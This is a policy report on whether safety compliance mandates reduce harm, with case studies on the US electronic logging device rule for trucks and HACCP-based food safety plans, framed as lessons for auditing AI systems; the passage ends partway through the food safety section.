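# Do Safety Compliance Mandates Reduce Harm? Evidence and Lessons for AI Audits

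## What counts as a compliance mandate that works?

A safety compliance mandate is a law meant to reduce harm indirectly. It requires firms to install a device, write a plan, keep records or admit inspectors, and lawmakers expect fewer crashes, illnesses, injuries or spills as a result. American regulators have used such mandates on trucking companies, meat plants and chemical works. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly requires a continuing process for finding and managing risks in high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

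Whether firms obey a mandate and whether the mandate prevents harm are separate questions. Compliance is fairly easy to check because it leaves records. Finding out whether a mandate prevents harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the law, and for many rules nobody has made that comparison.

### The instruments

A compliance instrument is whatever the law requires in order to make an activity safer. The main kinds are these:

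- Monitoring devices record what people or machines do. The electronic logging device in a truck cab, which tracks the driver's hours, is one.
- Written risk plans make a firm list its own hazards and set out how it will control them. Food plants, for example, must pick the steps in processing where they can remove a hazard, set a limit for each step, and record their checks.
- Checklists have staff confirm, item by item, that they have taken certain steps.
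- Inspections send an official to look.
- Third-party audits give the looking to an organisation that is neither the firm nor the regulator, though the firm often chooses it and pays it.

Laws usually combine several of these. For example, a firm must write a plan and keep records, which an inspector or auditor then reads. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that how often an inspector needs to visit depends on what the inspector is checking. An occasional visit is enough to confirm that a plant has bought refrigeration equipment, but checking that work surfaces are clean may require an inspector on site almost all the time, since some firms will clean only while someone is watching. Outside auditors help a regulator do more with its budget, but they probably have a reason to be slightly more lenient with the clients who pay them, so the regulator has to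 watch the auditor as well as the firm.

### From legal duty to less harm

Coglianese and Bennear (2005), in *Program Evaluation of Environmental Policies*, describe regulation as a chain in which officials adopt and implement a policy, firms change their behaviour, and this changes the outcome (the harm the policy exists to reduce). For compliance mandates, it helps to divide the chain into six steps: legal duty, adoption, recorded compliance, changed behaviour, lower hazard, and less harm.

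Suppose a law required every warehouse to test each forklift's brakes at the start of a shift and sign a log. Adoption fails if small warehouses never hear of the law, or hear of it but guess that no inspector will come. Recording fails if a warehouse buys the logbook but never fills it in. Even a complete log may not reflect a change in behaviour, because a supervisor could sign a whole week of entries on Friday afternoon without anyone testing the brakes. And if drivers do test the brakes conscientiously, the hazard may still remain, because the brakes were already fine and the real danger was people on foot crossing blind corners.

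The last link can also fail. Suppose the tests catch some bad brakes, and the warehouse, to avoid taking more forklifts out of service, sends its heaviest loads to a subcontractor whose machines the law doesn't cover. The warehouse floor becomes safer, but the injuries now happen at the subcontractor instead.

The Friday log is an example of paperwork compliance, which means meeting a rule's recorded requirements without a matching fall in the hazard. The subcontractor example shows displacement, a shift from a monitored form of risky behaviour to an unmonitored one. Researchers can take measurements at any link, but a good result at one link doesn't establish a good result at the next. For example, a rise in signed logs doesn't show that the hazard has fallen.

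### Technology, performance and management rules

Regulators also choose the stage of a firm's work at which to intervene. Coglianese and Lazer divide that work into planning, acting and output, and match a type of rule to each stage. A technology rule governs acting, for example by requiring every forklift to have a certain brake. A performance standard governs output by setting a measurable result, such as the distance within which a loaded forklift must stop, and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation governs planning. It requires a warehouse, for example, to study its own traffic, write a plan for the risks it finds and, under most such rules, follow the plan.

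In their account, a performance standard needs an output that the regulator can measure at a reasonable cost, and a technology rule needs firms that are similar and change little over time. Otherwise the brake that suits one warehouse will be useless or wasteful in the next. Regulators are left with management-based regulation when neither condition holds. Perishable meat, for example, may have to leave the plant before the laboratory results come back. Safe handling of chemicals has no simple test, and the American workplace rule on chemical processes covered more than 25,000 facilities of very different kinds. The people who run a facility know its weak points better than any visiting official, so the rule makes them do the analysis.

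Coglianese and Crum (2025) make the same argument about AI policy in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that AI tools vary too much and change too fast for fixed technical rules, and that developers know more about the tools than regulators do. They cite studies of toxic pollution and food poisoning as evidence that management-based rules can reduce risk, but add that good results are never guaranteed.

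Coglianese and Lazer observe that if only an insider would spot a hazard, the firm may be able to leave it out of the plan without being caught. They model the firm as making two decisions, whether to plan and whether to carry out the plan. Let C be the cost of making a plan and M the firm's gain or loss from carrying it out, which the firm learns only after planning. Without regulation, a firm plans if the expected value of M is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. The regulator can add one penalty for failing to plan and another for failing to carry out the plan.

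Sometimes it is enough to penalize firms for failing to plan. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to carry them out. The theory is that firms will find savings they had never looked for, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer think that more often the safest course will cost the firm money, so the regulator must enforce both planning and implementation. Enforcing only implementation can backfire. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a $1 million saving. Planning is then worth $100,000 to the firm, which comes out ahead if the plan costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a $2 million fix that the regulator would force the firm to make, the expected value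 drops to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning.

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, notes that some professionals call management rules "performance-based" because the rules let firms choose their own precautions. The label is wrong, since such rules prescribe actions (analyse, write, train, review) and set no limit on the resulting risk. A warehouse that does everything its plan requires complies with the rule even if its injury rate goes up.

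### What evidence of an effect requires

Massachusetts credited its toxics law with at least part of a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999, and of an 87% fall in toxic emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer report that many other New England states also had better-than-average declines in emissions over the period, without a comparable law. The before-and-after figures therefore can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes in the region.

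To judge whether a mandate works, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same firms over the same years without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from firms the mandate didn't cover. The best method is a randomised trial. If a lottery decides which firms come under the mandate, the two groups should be alike on average in size, management and everything else, and a later gap between them that is too large to be explained by chance is the effect of the mandate. Coglianese and Bennear describe true random experiments as rare or nonexistent in environmental policy.

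Without a lottery, the main danger is selection, because firms that adopt a safety practice early or volunteer for it are often safer already. Managers who sign up for a voluntary pollution programme, for example, may be the ones who would have cut pollution anyway. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) raises this problem for a widely used workplace safety certificate. The standard requires only processes and procedures, so a low injury rate among certified firms might reflect either the certificate or the sort of firm that applies for one. Selection can also run the other way, if firms with bad records seek the certificate to repair their reputation.

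Researchers can adjust for differences they can see, such as the size of a plant, by comparing large plants with large plants. They can't do this for a manager's conscience. Difference-in-differences gets around part of the problem by comparing changes instead of levels. It takes the change in the group that the mandate affects and subtracts the change in a less affected group over the same period. Any fixed gap between the groups, whatever its cause, drops out. Here is the forklift law again, with invented injury rates per 1,000 warehouse workers:

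| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| State without the law | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −5 |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the law appears to have prevented 15 injuries per 1,000 workers. If we compare only the two states' rates afterwards, 45 against 20, the law appears to have done serious harm. Difference-in-differences uses the second state's fall of 10 as an estimate of how much injuries would have fallen in the first state without the law, which leaves a fall of 5 attributable to the law.

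That answer depends on three assumptions listed in *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026). The first is that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. The second is that nobody reacted to the law before it took effect. If warehouses had fixed their brakes a year early, the "before" figure would already include some of the benefit. The third is that the law did not affect the comparison group. A chain with warehouses in both states might introduce the brake log everywhere, which would make the law look less effective than it is. If dangerous work moved across the border, the law would look more effective than it is.

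The parallel-trends assumption also depends on whether researchers measure changes in absolute or percentage terms. According to *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025), the estimate changes with this choice of scale in most applications. In the table, switching to percentages reverses the conclusion. Injuries fell by a quarter in the state with the law and by a third in the state without it. If the trends would have been parallel in percentage terms, the first state's rate should have dropped to 40 without the law, so its actual rate of 45 means that the law increased injuries. The two scales give different answers because the states started at very different rates, and they would agree if both states had started at the same rate. A study that compares similar groups therefore deserves more trust than one that relies on the subtraction to make unlike groups comparable.

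This kind of comparison gave a more encouraging answer when applied to real planning laws than the Massachusetts record could. Coglianese and Bennear report an evaluation by Bennear (then publishing as Snyder) of pollution planning laws in 14 states. It compared more than a decade of data from manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws, and found that the laws were associated with a fall of roughly 30% in toxic releases. This is evidence of an effect on releases, which are a decent proxy for illness, but the evaluation did not measure illness itself. The release data are also self-reported, omit plants below a reporting threshold, and give a kilogram of a mild toxin the same weight as a kilogram of a dangerous one.

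Mandates also create a data problem. When firms report data only because a law requires it, the data cover only the firms subject to the law and start only when it takes effect, so researchers have no earlier data and no comparison group. When a law covers a whole industry at once, the best available comparison may be with firms that had already adopted the practice, since the mandate changed little for them. But those firms chose to adopt it early, so they may differ from the rest in ways that also affect outcomes.

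### Three verdicts

The evidence on a mandate can support one of three conclusions: the mandate reduced harm, it did not, or nobody measured well enough to know. Concluding that it reduced harm requires a credible comparison and a measure of the harm itself, or of something closely tied to it. That conclusion doesn't settle whether the mandate was worth its cost.

People often confuse the other two. A study that finds no effect supports "it did not" only if it could have detected a worthwhile reduction, which is hard when disasters are rare. If an industry averages four serious accidents a year and a mandate halves the risk, the next year might bring two. But if accidents strike independently, the industry would have two or fewer in about 24% of years without the mandate, so one year's count is weak evidence either way.

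One response is to track leading indicators, which are measurable events or conditions that come before harm, such as near misses. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, from the same 2018 report, recommends that regulators of high-hazard industries collect such data, but cautions that these indicators may be too loosely linked to major accidents to support an enforceable standard. It also concludes that systematic research is lacking on which types of regulation work and under what conditions.

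Often, though, the third verdict applies simply because no one checked. The UK Food Standards Agency's *Good Practice Regulatory Change* cites a 2021 finding by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, that fewer than a quarter of its members systematically assessed whether regulations achieve their objectives. More have since taken up such reviews, according to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* (2025), which describes any new rule as an experiment. Yet fewer than half of the members set clear benchmarks and performance indicators when they design a rule, and if nobody records a baseline before the rule takes effect, it is very hard to recover one afterwards.

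## Did electronic logging devices make trucking safer?

The United States has limited truck drivers' hours since 1935, and for decades drivers recorded their own hours in paper logbooks. Since December 2017, nearly all long-distance drivers have had to use an electronic logging device, which records driving time from the truck's engine. Inspectors then found drivers breaking the hours limits less often. But the main study of the mandate found no fall in crashes among the small carriers it affected most, and some evidence of a rise.

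### The limits and the devices

The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) gives the limits as of March 2020. Drivers could work up to 14 hours a day and drive for up to 11 of them, and then had to take at least 10 hours off. They also had to take a 30-minute break before driving past their eighth hour on duty. Regulators revised the rules that September but kept the 14-hour limit.

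The limits are meant to keep tired drivers off the road, but hours are only a stand-in for tiredness. Inspectors have no test for fatigue like the blood test for alcohol, and no law can make a driver sleep during the ten hours off. In June 2014 a truck hit the back of a limousine bus carrying the comedian Tracy Morgan and killed one passenger. Before his shift began, the truck's driver had spent 12 hours driving his own vehicle from Georgia to Delaware, which a logging device in the truck would not have recorded.

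Most long-distance carriers pay by the mile, so drivers had a reason to exceed the limit on driving hours, and paper logs made violations easy to hide. Congress ordered the switch to electronic devices in 2012. The Department of Transportation's Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, finished the detailed rule in 2015, and it took effect on December 18, 2017.

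An electronic logging device connects to the engine, records driving time and transmits the log to the inspector at a roadside check. But when the truck is stationary, drivers still report for themselves whether they are working or resting. The National Academies' *Compensation, Working Conditions, and Safe Driving in Long-Distance Trucking* (2024) describes how drivers can exploit this by logging a wait at a warehouse dock as time off, which leaves more of their weekly allowance for driving.

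### A forecast too small to see in the totals

In 2015 the Department of Transportation estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to a research summary from the University of Arkansas. In 2017, the last year before the mandate took hold, truck crashes killed 4,761 people, 841 of them in trucks. Preventing 26 deaths would have cut that total by about half of one percent.

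Nobody could detect a change that small in the national death count. If each death were independent of the others, chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 70 in either direction (the square root of 4,761). The actual variation is larger because one crash can kill several people, and because traffic and the economy change from year to year. Fatal crashes involving large trucks rose 13% between 2020 and 2021, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*, a trade news report. The national count therefore can't show whether the mandate worked exactly as forecast or caused 26 more deaths a year. For the same reason, the rise in fatal truck crashes after 2016, which critics sometimes cite, is almost no evidence about the devices' effect.

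Researchers therefore have to look at the carriers whose behaviour the mandate changed.

### Trucks that already had the devices

Early evidence suggested that the devices improved safety. Before the mandate, researchers under contract to FMCSA collected records from 11 carriers, covering 82,943 crashes and 15.6 billion miles. They compared trucks with and without the devices, adjusting for the year, the carrier, other safety equipment and whether the truck ran long-haul or regional. Trucks with the devices had an 11.7% lower crash rate and 53% fewer violations of the driving-hours limits.

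But the sample consisted of medium and large carriers, mostly the larger for-hire ones, that had chosen to install the devices. The results may not carry over to firms that are forced to install them, a general problem with volunteer samples that a later section discusses. The researchers also found no statistically significant fall in fatigue-related crashes, the kind the devices should prevent, though the data may have included too few of these crashes to show whether the devices reduced them.

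Another result is hard to explain by reduced fatigue. The total crash rate was 11.7% lower in trucks with the devices, but the rate of preventable crashes, those that a professional driver could and should have avoided, was only 5.1% lower. The rate of crashes that drivers could do little about must therefore have been more than 11.7% lower. If the devices worked by keeping drivers rested, preventable crashes should show the larger difference. Perhaps the trucks with devices ran on safer roads or differed in some other way that the adjustments missed.

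### What happened when the devices became compulsory

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019), in *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, estimated the mandate's effect using a difference-in-differences comparison. They later published the work in the *Journal of Operations Management*. Their data cover four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 1, 2017 to September 1, 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed devices years before they had to, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group and compared them with smaller carriers, which were the most likely to have waited for the deadline.

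Inspectors were fairly lenient with drivers without devices until April 1, 2018, when the penalties increased. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' logistics trade article in MHL News, gives their raw figures. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log or too many hours at the wheel, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. The share fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement, then levelled off. The researchers think it stopped falling because roadside inspections are rare enough that some drivers still consider a violation worth the risk.

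If breaking the hours limits were a dominant cause of crashes, these carriers should have had the largest fall in crashes. The changes between roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018 went the other way:

| | Independent owner-operators | Carriers with 2 to 6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per week | +11.6% | a similar rise | slight fall, not significant |
| Unsafe-driving violations per week | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |

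Police and inspectors recorded 248 unsafe driving violations a week by independent owner-operators in 2017 and 356 a week in 2018. These violations include speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often.

In the published estimates, hours violations at single-truck carriers fell 43% and unsafe-driving violations rose 26%. (The 43 in the table is unrelated and describes a rise.) Small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to large carriers' crashes, and may have risen. The researchers' explanation is that drivers who could no longer stretch their hours tried to cover the same distance in less time.

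The pattern across carriers supports attributing the rise in unsafe driving to the mandate. Unsafe driving rose most among one-truck businesses, less among carriers with a few trucks, and hardly at all among large carriers, for whom the mandate changed almost nothing. Bad weather or heavier traffic in 2018 would not obviously produce that ordering.

### How well the finding holds up

The data end eight and a half months after the mandate began and only five months after strict enforcement did. Drivers may have rushed at first and later learned to plan their days around the device, in which case the study covers the period when the effects were worst. The researchers concluded only that the mandate did not "immediately" reduce accidents. Some small carriers probably also bought devices during 2017, before the deadline, which would make every estimate too small.

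A bigger worry is that the control group, eight very large companies, differs from a person with one truck in customers, schedules and bargaining power. If 2018 was a busy year for freight and small carriers took most of the extra work, they would have driven more miles and had more crashes even with no change in the risk per mile. Scott and his colleagues adjusted for a national index of freight shipments, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, and small carriers still showed no improvement. But these measures, as described in the paper, track the total amount of freight better than the distance each small carrier drove.

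Other possible errors would make the mandate look more effective than it was. If the devices made small carriers less productive and customers moved their freight to large ones, crashes should have moved with the freight. Small carriers would then have looked safer without driving any more safely, yet no improvement appeared. The choice between absolute and percentage changes can reverse a difference-in-differences result, but it does not change the sign of the crash comparison, because small carriers' crashes rose while large carriers' crashes fell slightly.

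The study is decent evidence against a large safety benefit among small carriers in the first year, but it probably can't exclude a benefit as small as the one the department forecast. Tractor-trailers alone have about 52,000 injury crashes a year, according to the National Academies chapter, so the forecast reduction of 1,844 crashes would be at most a few percent of the total. Crash counts for small carriers changed by more than that, for reasons nobody can fully separate.

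The trucking industry objected to the speeding result. Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, told the trucking magazine CCJ that he had seen a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry when he compared the eight months before April 1, 2018 with the eight months after. Bryan credited the tracking systems that carriers often buy with their logging devices, since drivers slow down when the office can see their speed. He did not dispute the finding on crashes.

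Both results could be true. Bryan counted the whole industry, including big fleets with an office that watches speeds, whereas an owner-operator with one truck has no boss looking at the data. His comparison is also weaker. It has no control group, it compares autumn and winter with spring and summer, and three and a half months of his "before" period fall after the mandate began. FMCSA's later figures suggest that any decline did not last, since the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023.

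Congress asked the Department of Transportation to analyze the mandate's cost and effectiveness. According to FreightWaves, the department could not confirm that the devices had improved safety. The share of driver inspections that found at least one violation of the hours limits fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to about 0.77% in December 2021. (These percentages are far below those for owner-operators above because they cover all carriers and count fewer kinds of violation.) But the hours rules changed in September 2020, the pandemic brought exemptions for carriers hauling relief supplies, and a new national drug and alcohol database for drivers came into use. The department said these "confounding factors" made it difficult to separate the effects.

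The report asserted that better compliance reduces the risk of fatigue-related crashes. That may well be right, but the report assumed the link that the mandate's critics question. Nobody has measured the effect on crashes across trucking as a whole well enough to know. The evidence for small carriers is somewhat worse, because the one serious attempt to measure the effect did not find a fall in crashes.

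### Pay by the mile

The displacement explanation depends on drivers being paid by the mile. Suppose a driver earns 60 cents a mile and averages 60 miles an hour. The driver makes $432 by driving 12 hours and falsifying a paper log to hide the extra hour, compared with $396 for the legal 11 hours. To make up the $36 difference without breaking the hours limit, the driver has to average about 65.5 miles an hour.

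Waiting at loading docks adds to the pressure, because that time counts against the 14-hour day and few carriers pay for it. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that these delays cost the average driver $1,300 to $1,500 a year, and they encourage speeding by leaving less time to drive. Large carriers can reduce the waiting by keeping spare trailers at customers' warehouses, so that a driver drops one and leaves with another, but a one-truck business has to wait.

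No one knows whether a different pay system would make drivers safer. The National Academies found no randomised trial of pay among commercial truck drivers. Comparing drivers under different pay systems doesn't help much either, because almost all long-distance truckload drivers are paid by the mile or load, and the few paid by the hour tend to do different work. Pay by the mile plausibly gives drivers a reason to hurry when a device caps their hours, but the case for this rests mostly on economic reasoning.

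If the reasoning is right, regulators could ease the time pressure on drivers or limit their speed directly. Scott and his colleagues suggested studying more flexible hours, especially for small carriers. FMCSA is preparing two trials for 2027, one that would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock and another that would let them split their rest into different blocks (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Hours of Service Pilot Programs*, 2026). The government has withdrawn a proposal to put speed limiters on heavy vehicles, on the grounds that trucks moving slower than the traffic around them are a hazard. FMCSA's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) lists the withdrawal as an achievement and reaffirms that trucks built before 2000 are exempt from the logging device requirement.

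### When would the trade do more harm than good?

If the published estimates are right, the mandate led to 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more unsafe driving among single-truck carriers. Whether this increased deaths overall depends on how many crashes each behaviour was causing beforehand.

Let H be the number of crashes that hours violations caused before the mandate, and U the number that unsafe driving caused. If crashes rise and fall in proportion to violations, then

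change in crashes = 0.26 × U − 0.43 × H

The mandate is harmful when unsafe driving causes more than about 1.65 times as many crashes as hours violations do (U/H > 0.43/0.26).

For a rough idea of the real ratio, there is a federal study from 2006 that examined 967 crashes involving large trucks. Investigators judged that the truck driver was fatigued in 13.0% of cases and travelling too fast for conditions in 22.9%. They also noted aggressive driving in 6.6% and following too closely in 4.9%. Other estimates put fatigue at up to 20% of truck and bus crashes. Here is what the formula gives with different choices:

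| Share of crashes for H | Share of crashes for U | Ratio U/H | Change per 100 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, 13.0% | Too fast, 22.9% | 1.76 | +0.4 |
| Fatigue, 20% | Too fast, 22.9% | 1.15 | −2.6 |
| Fatigue, 13.0% | Too fast, aggressive or too close, 34.4% | 2.65 | +3.4 |

The answer changes sign depending on which plausible figure is used, and none of the figures is quite right. The 2006 investigators recorded conditions that were present at the time of a crash but may not have caused it, and the three kinds of bad driving in the last row overlap. Fatigue is also a poor measure of H. Many drivers within their legal hours are tired because of sleep apnoea or a bad night, and the device does nothing for them, so H should probably be lower. But crash investigators tend to miss fatigue, which would make H higher. A National Academies panel concluded in 2016 that there was not enough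 information to reliably estimate how many crashes fatigue causes.

The proportionality assumption is very strong. It requires the violations that disappeared to have been as dangerous, on average, as the ones that remained, and the new unsafe driving to be as dangerous as the old. It also requires recorded violations to track what drivers do. But the device might mainly stop drivers who ran twenty minutes over, while the ones who drive all night find a way around it. Likewise, someone who speeds up from 60 to 65 miles an hour to make up time is less dangerous than someone already weaving through traffic at 80. Some hours violations are for a missing log, which hurts nobody if the driver was rested.

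There is some direct evidence that crashes don't simply scale with hours violations. The National Academies' *Analysis of Carrier-Level Safety Data* (2024) followed 1,365 large carriers from 2009 to 2022. Carriers that relied entirely on leased owner-operators had 32% more hours violations than carriers that used only employees, after adjustment for size, type of freight and other traits. Yet they had about 5% fewer injury crashes and 7% fewer crashes that required a tow. The report offers no clear explanation but suggests that owner-operators might simply be more experienced. The comparison isn't causal, but the result would be hard to explain if crashes simply scaled with hours violations.

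So the 1.65 figure can't establish whether the mandate caused deaths, but it does show that a small deterioration in unmonitored behaviour can cancel a larger improvement in the behaviour a device monitors.

### False logs on registered devices

The 43% fall was in violations that inspectors found, so some of it could reflect drivers who still exceeded their hours but whose logs looked better. The rise in unsafe driving is a reason to doubt that this explains most of the fall in 2018, because drivers who could still fake their logs would have had no new reason to hurry. Fraud has since become a serious problem, and it often involves the companies that supply the devices.

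After a truck hit a bus in 2022, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the truck driver was fatigued. The log showed two drivers sharing the work, but investigators found no evidence that the second one existed. *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that the carrier, Triton Logistics, had told the driver to stop when he ran out of hours and call its hours-of-service department. Staff there would log him out and log in a fictitious driver so that he could keep driving. FMCSA later found similar cases.

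Other carriers have the device's supplier edit the logs. A specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of roadside inspectors and other safety officials, said that tampered devices "usually look perfect". In many cases, he said, the supplier also alters the shipping papers to match. That defeats the obvious check of comparing the log with other documents.

Part of the problem is that suppliers certify that their own devices meet the federal specification. For years FMCSA added these devices to its official register without testing them, inspecting the hardware or validating the software. Canada, by contrast, requires an approved third party to verify each device. A supplier that lost its American registration could also return easily. Zach Meiborg, who runs a trucking company and campaigns on the issue, said that such firms copy their code and open a new company the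 following week. In *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* (Wilkens, 2026), researchers at a freight industry association report that dozens of registered devices may run on the same few software platforms, so removing one device can leave the same problem in others.

In December 2025 FMCSA announced an overhaul of how it vets devices. Its staff now check an applicant's contact details, specifications and device images, and compare each application with the lists of active and revoked devices before approving it. This should catch the most obvious re-registrations. But suppliers still certify their own devices, and the agency does not test them in a laboratory or on the road.

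Roadside enforcement also became stricter. In March 2026 the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance issued guidance that separates ordinary false logs from tampering with the device's data. Inspectors can order a driver off the road for 10 hours for tampering. The guidance did not change the hours limits. FMCSA revoked 79 devices between January 2025 and May 20, 2026, according to CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026). On November 12 FMCSA removed 133 at once, the most ever, including 12 that suppliers had withdrawn themselves. Carriers had 60 days to replace the 121 revoked devices, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026).

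Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, reports allegations that some suppliers ran a support line that carriers could call to erase driving time while the truck was still moving, and that others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs reportedly showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour because the supplier had shortened the driving time without shortening the route.

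Carriers cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers, Lockridge (2026) reports in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*. The Alliance calculated this by matching the results of a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026 with two years of carriers' crash records. It warned that the finding is only an association. Inspectors also took more of these carriers' vehicles off the road as unfit, and false logs don't cause mechanical problems such as worn brakes. Many carriers that cheat on hours are probably careless about everything else too, so the 55.7% is not an estimate of how much honest logs would reduce crashes. A tampering citation may still be a good way to choose whom to inspect next.

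The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group, wants the United States to follow Canada in requiring independent certification of the devices. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the group's November 2026 plan, which makes six recommendations. The group believes FMCSA could carry out three of them fairly quickly without new regulations. Independent certification would help with devices built to cheat, but it would do less to stop a carrier from inventing a second driver on a sound device. To address that problem, the National Transportation Safety Board has recommended that devices keep an audit log of who edited the driver list and when.

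The government has fallen behind schedule in changing the rule. In its summer 2025 agenda, it planned to propose a change by May 2026, but FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs* later gave the date as November 2026. In late October, the agency was still considering changes to its oversight of the devices, according to *FMCSA’s Barrs* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). Suppliers were still certifying their own devices in mid-November, nearly nine years after the mandate took effect.

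## Did preventive food safety plans reduce illness?

Preparing a food safety plan takes more judgment than recording a driver's hours with a logging device, because the firm has to work out for itself what could make its customers ill and how to prevent it. The United States has required these plans from meat and poultry plants since the late 1990s, from juice makers since 2002, and from most other food manufacturers under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011.

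The juice rule probably prevented several hundred illnesses a year. Chicken became much cleaner after the poultry rule, but any fall in illness seems to have come early and then stopped. Nobody knows what the 2011 Act achieved, because the agency responsible started work on measuring its results but never finished.

### How a plan works

These rules build on a method called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP (pronounced "hassip"). It dates from the 1960s, when NASA asked the Pillsbury Company to help it provide safe food for astronauts, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012). A company that presses apples into juice would apply it like this:

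1. The company lists what could go wrong at each stage, from the delivery of the apples to the sealing of the bottle. Apples that have touched animal droppings may carry dangerous *E. coli* bacteria, for example, and pressing spreads the bacteria from one apple through a whole tank. This is the hazard analysis.
2. It picks the stages where control is essential, which are the critical control points. The main one here is the pasteuriser, which heats the juice.
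3. It sets a critical limit for that stage, such as 71°C for six seconds.
4. Staff monitor the limit, for example with a thermometer that records the temperature throughout the run.
5. If the temperature drops too low, staff take corrective action. They hold back the under-heated juice, reheat it or throw it away, and repair the fault.
6. The company verifies the system by calibrating the thermometer, reviewing the logs and confirming that this much heat kills enough bacteria.
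7. It keeps records of all this for itself and for inspectors.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees almost 80% of the American food supply, made the case for this approach in its 2001 final rule for juice, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point*. No two processors use the same ingredients, methods and building, so each has to find its own control points. The records let an inspector review weeks of production instead of a single day, and they may reveal a temperature drifting down before it crosses the limit. The FDA rejected the option of inspecting more often instead, because that would take a lot of resources and shift the burden of ensuring safety from companies to the government.

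The hazard analysis is the weak point. If the company overlooks a hazard, the juice can still make people ill even if staff carry out every later step perfectly.

### What the 2011 Act added

Before the Food Safety Modernization Act, FDA mostly reacted to outbreaks. The Act directed the agency to focus on prevention, and FDA issued nine main rules to do so. The central one for factories is the preventive controls rule for human food, issued in September 2015. It requires a written food safety plan with a hazard analysis, controls for the hazards, monitoring, corrective action and verification.

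Most of this is HACCP, but the rule goes beyond critical control points to cover cleaning, allergens and suppliers. In a biscuit factory, the obvious control point is the oven, which kills Salmonella. But a dirty conveyor belt can contaminate the biscuits after baking, and a wrong label can lead someone with a peanut allergy to eat peanuts. These added areas are harder to measure with a single number, such as a temperature, and for most foods the rule sets no limit on how much contamination may remain.

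CDC's *2018 FSMA Annual Report*, by a working group that advised the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives an early account of how companies responded. According to the report, the biggest changes for industry were better documentation and better or updated training. Most large companies already had good programmes and changed little, while many medium and small ones had to change a lot. These findings are consistent with companies improving their paperwork without making food safer, but they don't establish that this happened, because better-trained workers may well clean conveyor belts more thoroughly and the smallest companies did not yet have to comply.

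Researchers could have used the gap between large and small companies to measure the rule's effect. Large companies could have served as the less affected group, as large carriers did in the trucking study, and smaller companies had later deadlines. But researchers would have needed to know which company caused each outbreak, and investigators never find the source of many outbreaks. The working group thought researchers still needed to investigate whether outbreaks came mainly from larger or smaller companies.

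### Counting plans instead of illnesses

*Food Safety* (2026), a January report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that FDA had not analysed whether any of its nine rules was helping to prevent illness. FDA had largely limited itself to tracking compliance with three of them: the preventive controls rules for human and for animal food, and a rule that makes importers check their foreign suppliers.

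FDA publishes how often inspectors find that a factory has a written food safety plan. Compliance was relatively high from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, but having a written plan doesn't show that the factory follows it or that fewer people get sick.

FDA began identifying data for performance measures in 2016 but did not finish, which officials attributed to competing priorities such as the pandemic and issuing the rules. In October 2024 it set up an Office of Strategic Programs, whose job included evaluating the food programme. In March 2025 FDA's parent department announced staff cuts that included key people in that office, and by May the office no longer existed. In July 2026 officials told GAO they were hiring one full-time employee, who would spend part of the time measuring aspects of the animal food rule, but they reported no equivalent step for human food.

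The Act doesn't require FDA to evaluate the rules, and officials said they had put implementation first. That was sensible in 2015, but FDA set no measurable targets for the rules at the start, which will make a later evaluation harder.

FDA has also fallen behind on the inspections that are supposed to check whether companies follow their plans. The Act requires it to inspect each high-risk domestic facility at least once every three years and every other domestic facility at least once every five. GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections* found that FDA had missed these targets in every year from fiscal 2018 to 2023. It came close in the first two years, then fell far behind during the pandemic:

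| Facilities due for inspection that FDA neither inspected nor tried to inspect | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 40% | 49% |
| Other | 38% | 74% |

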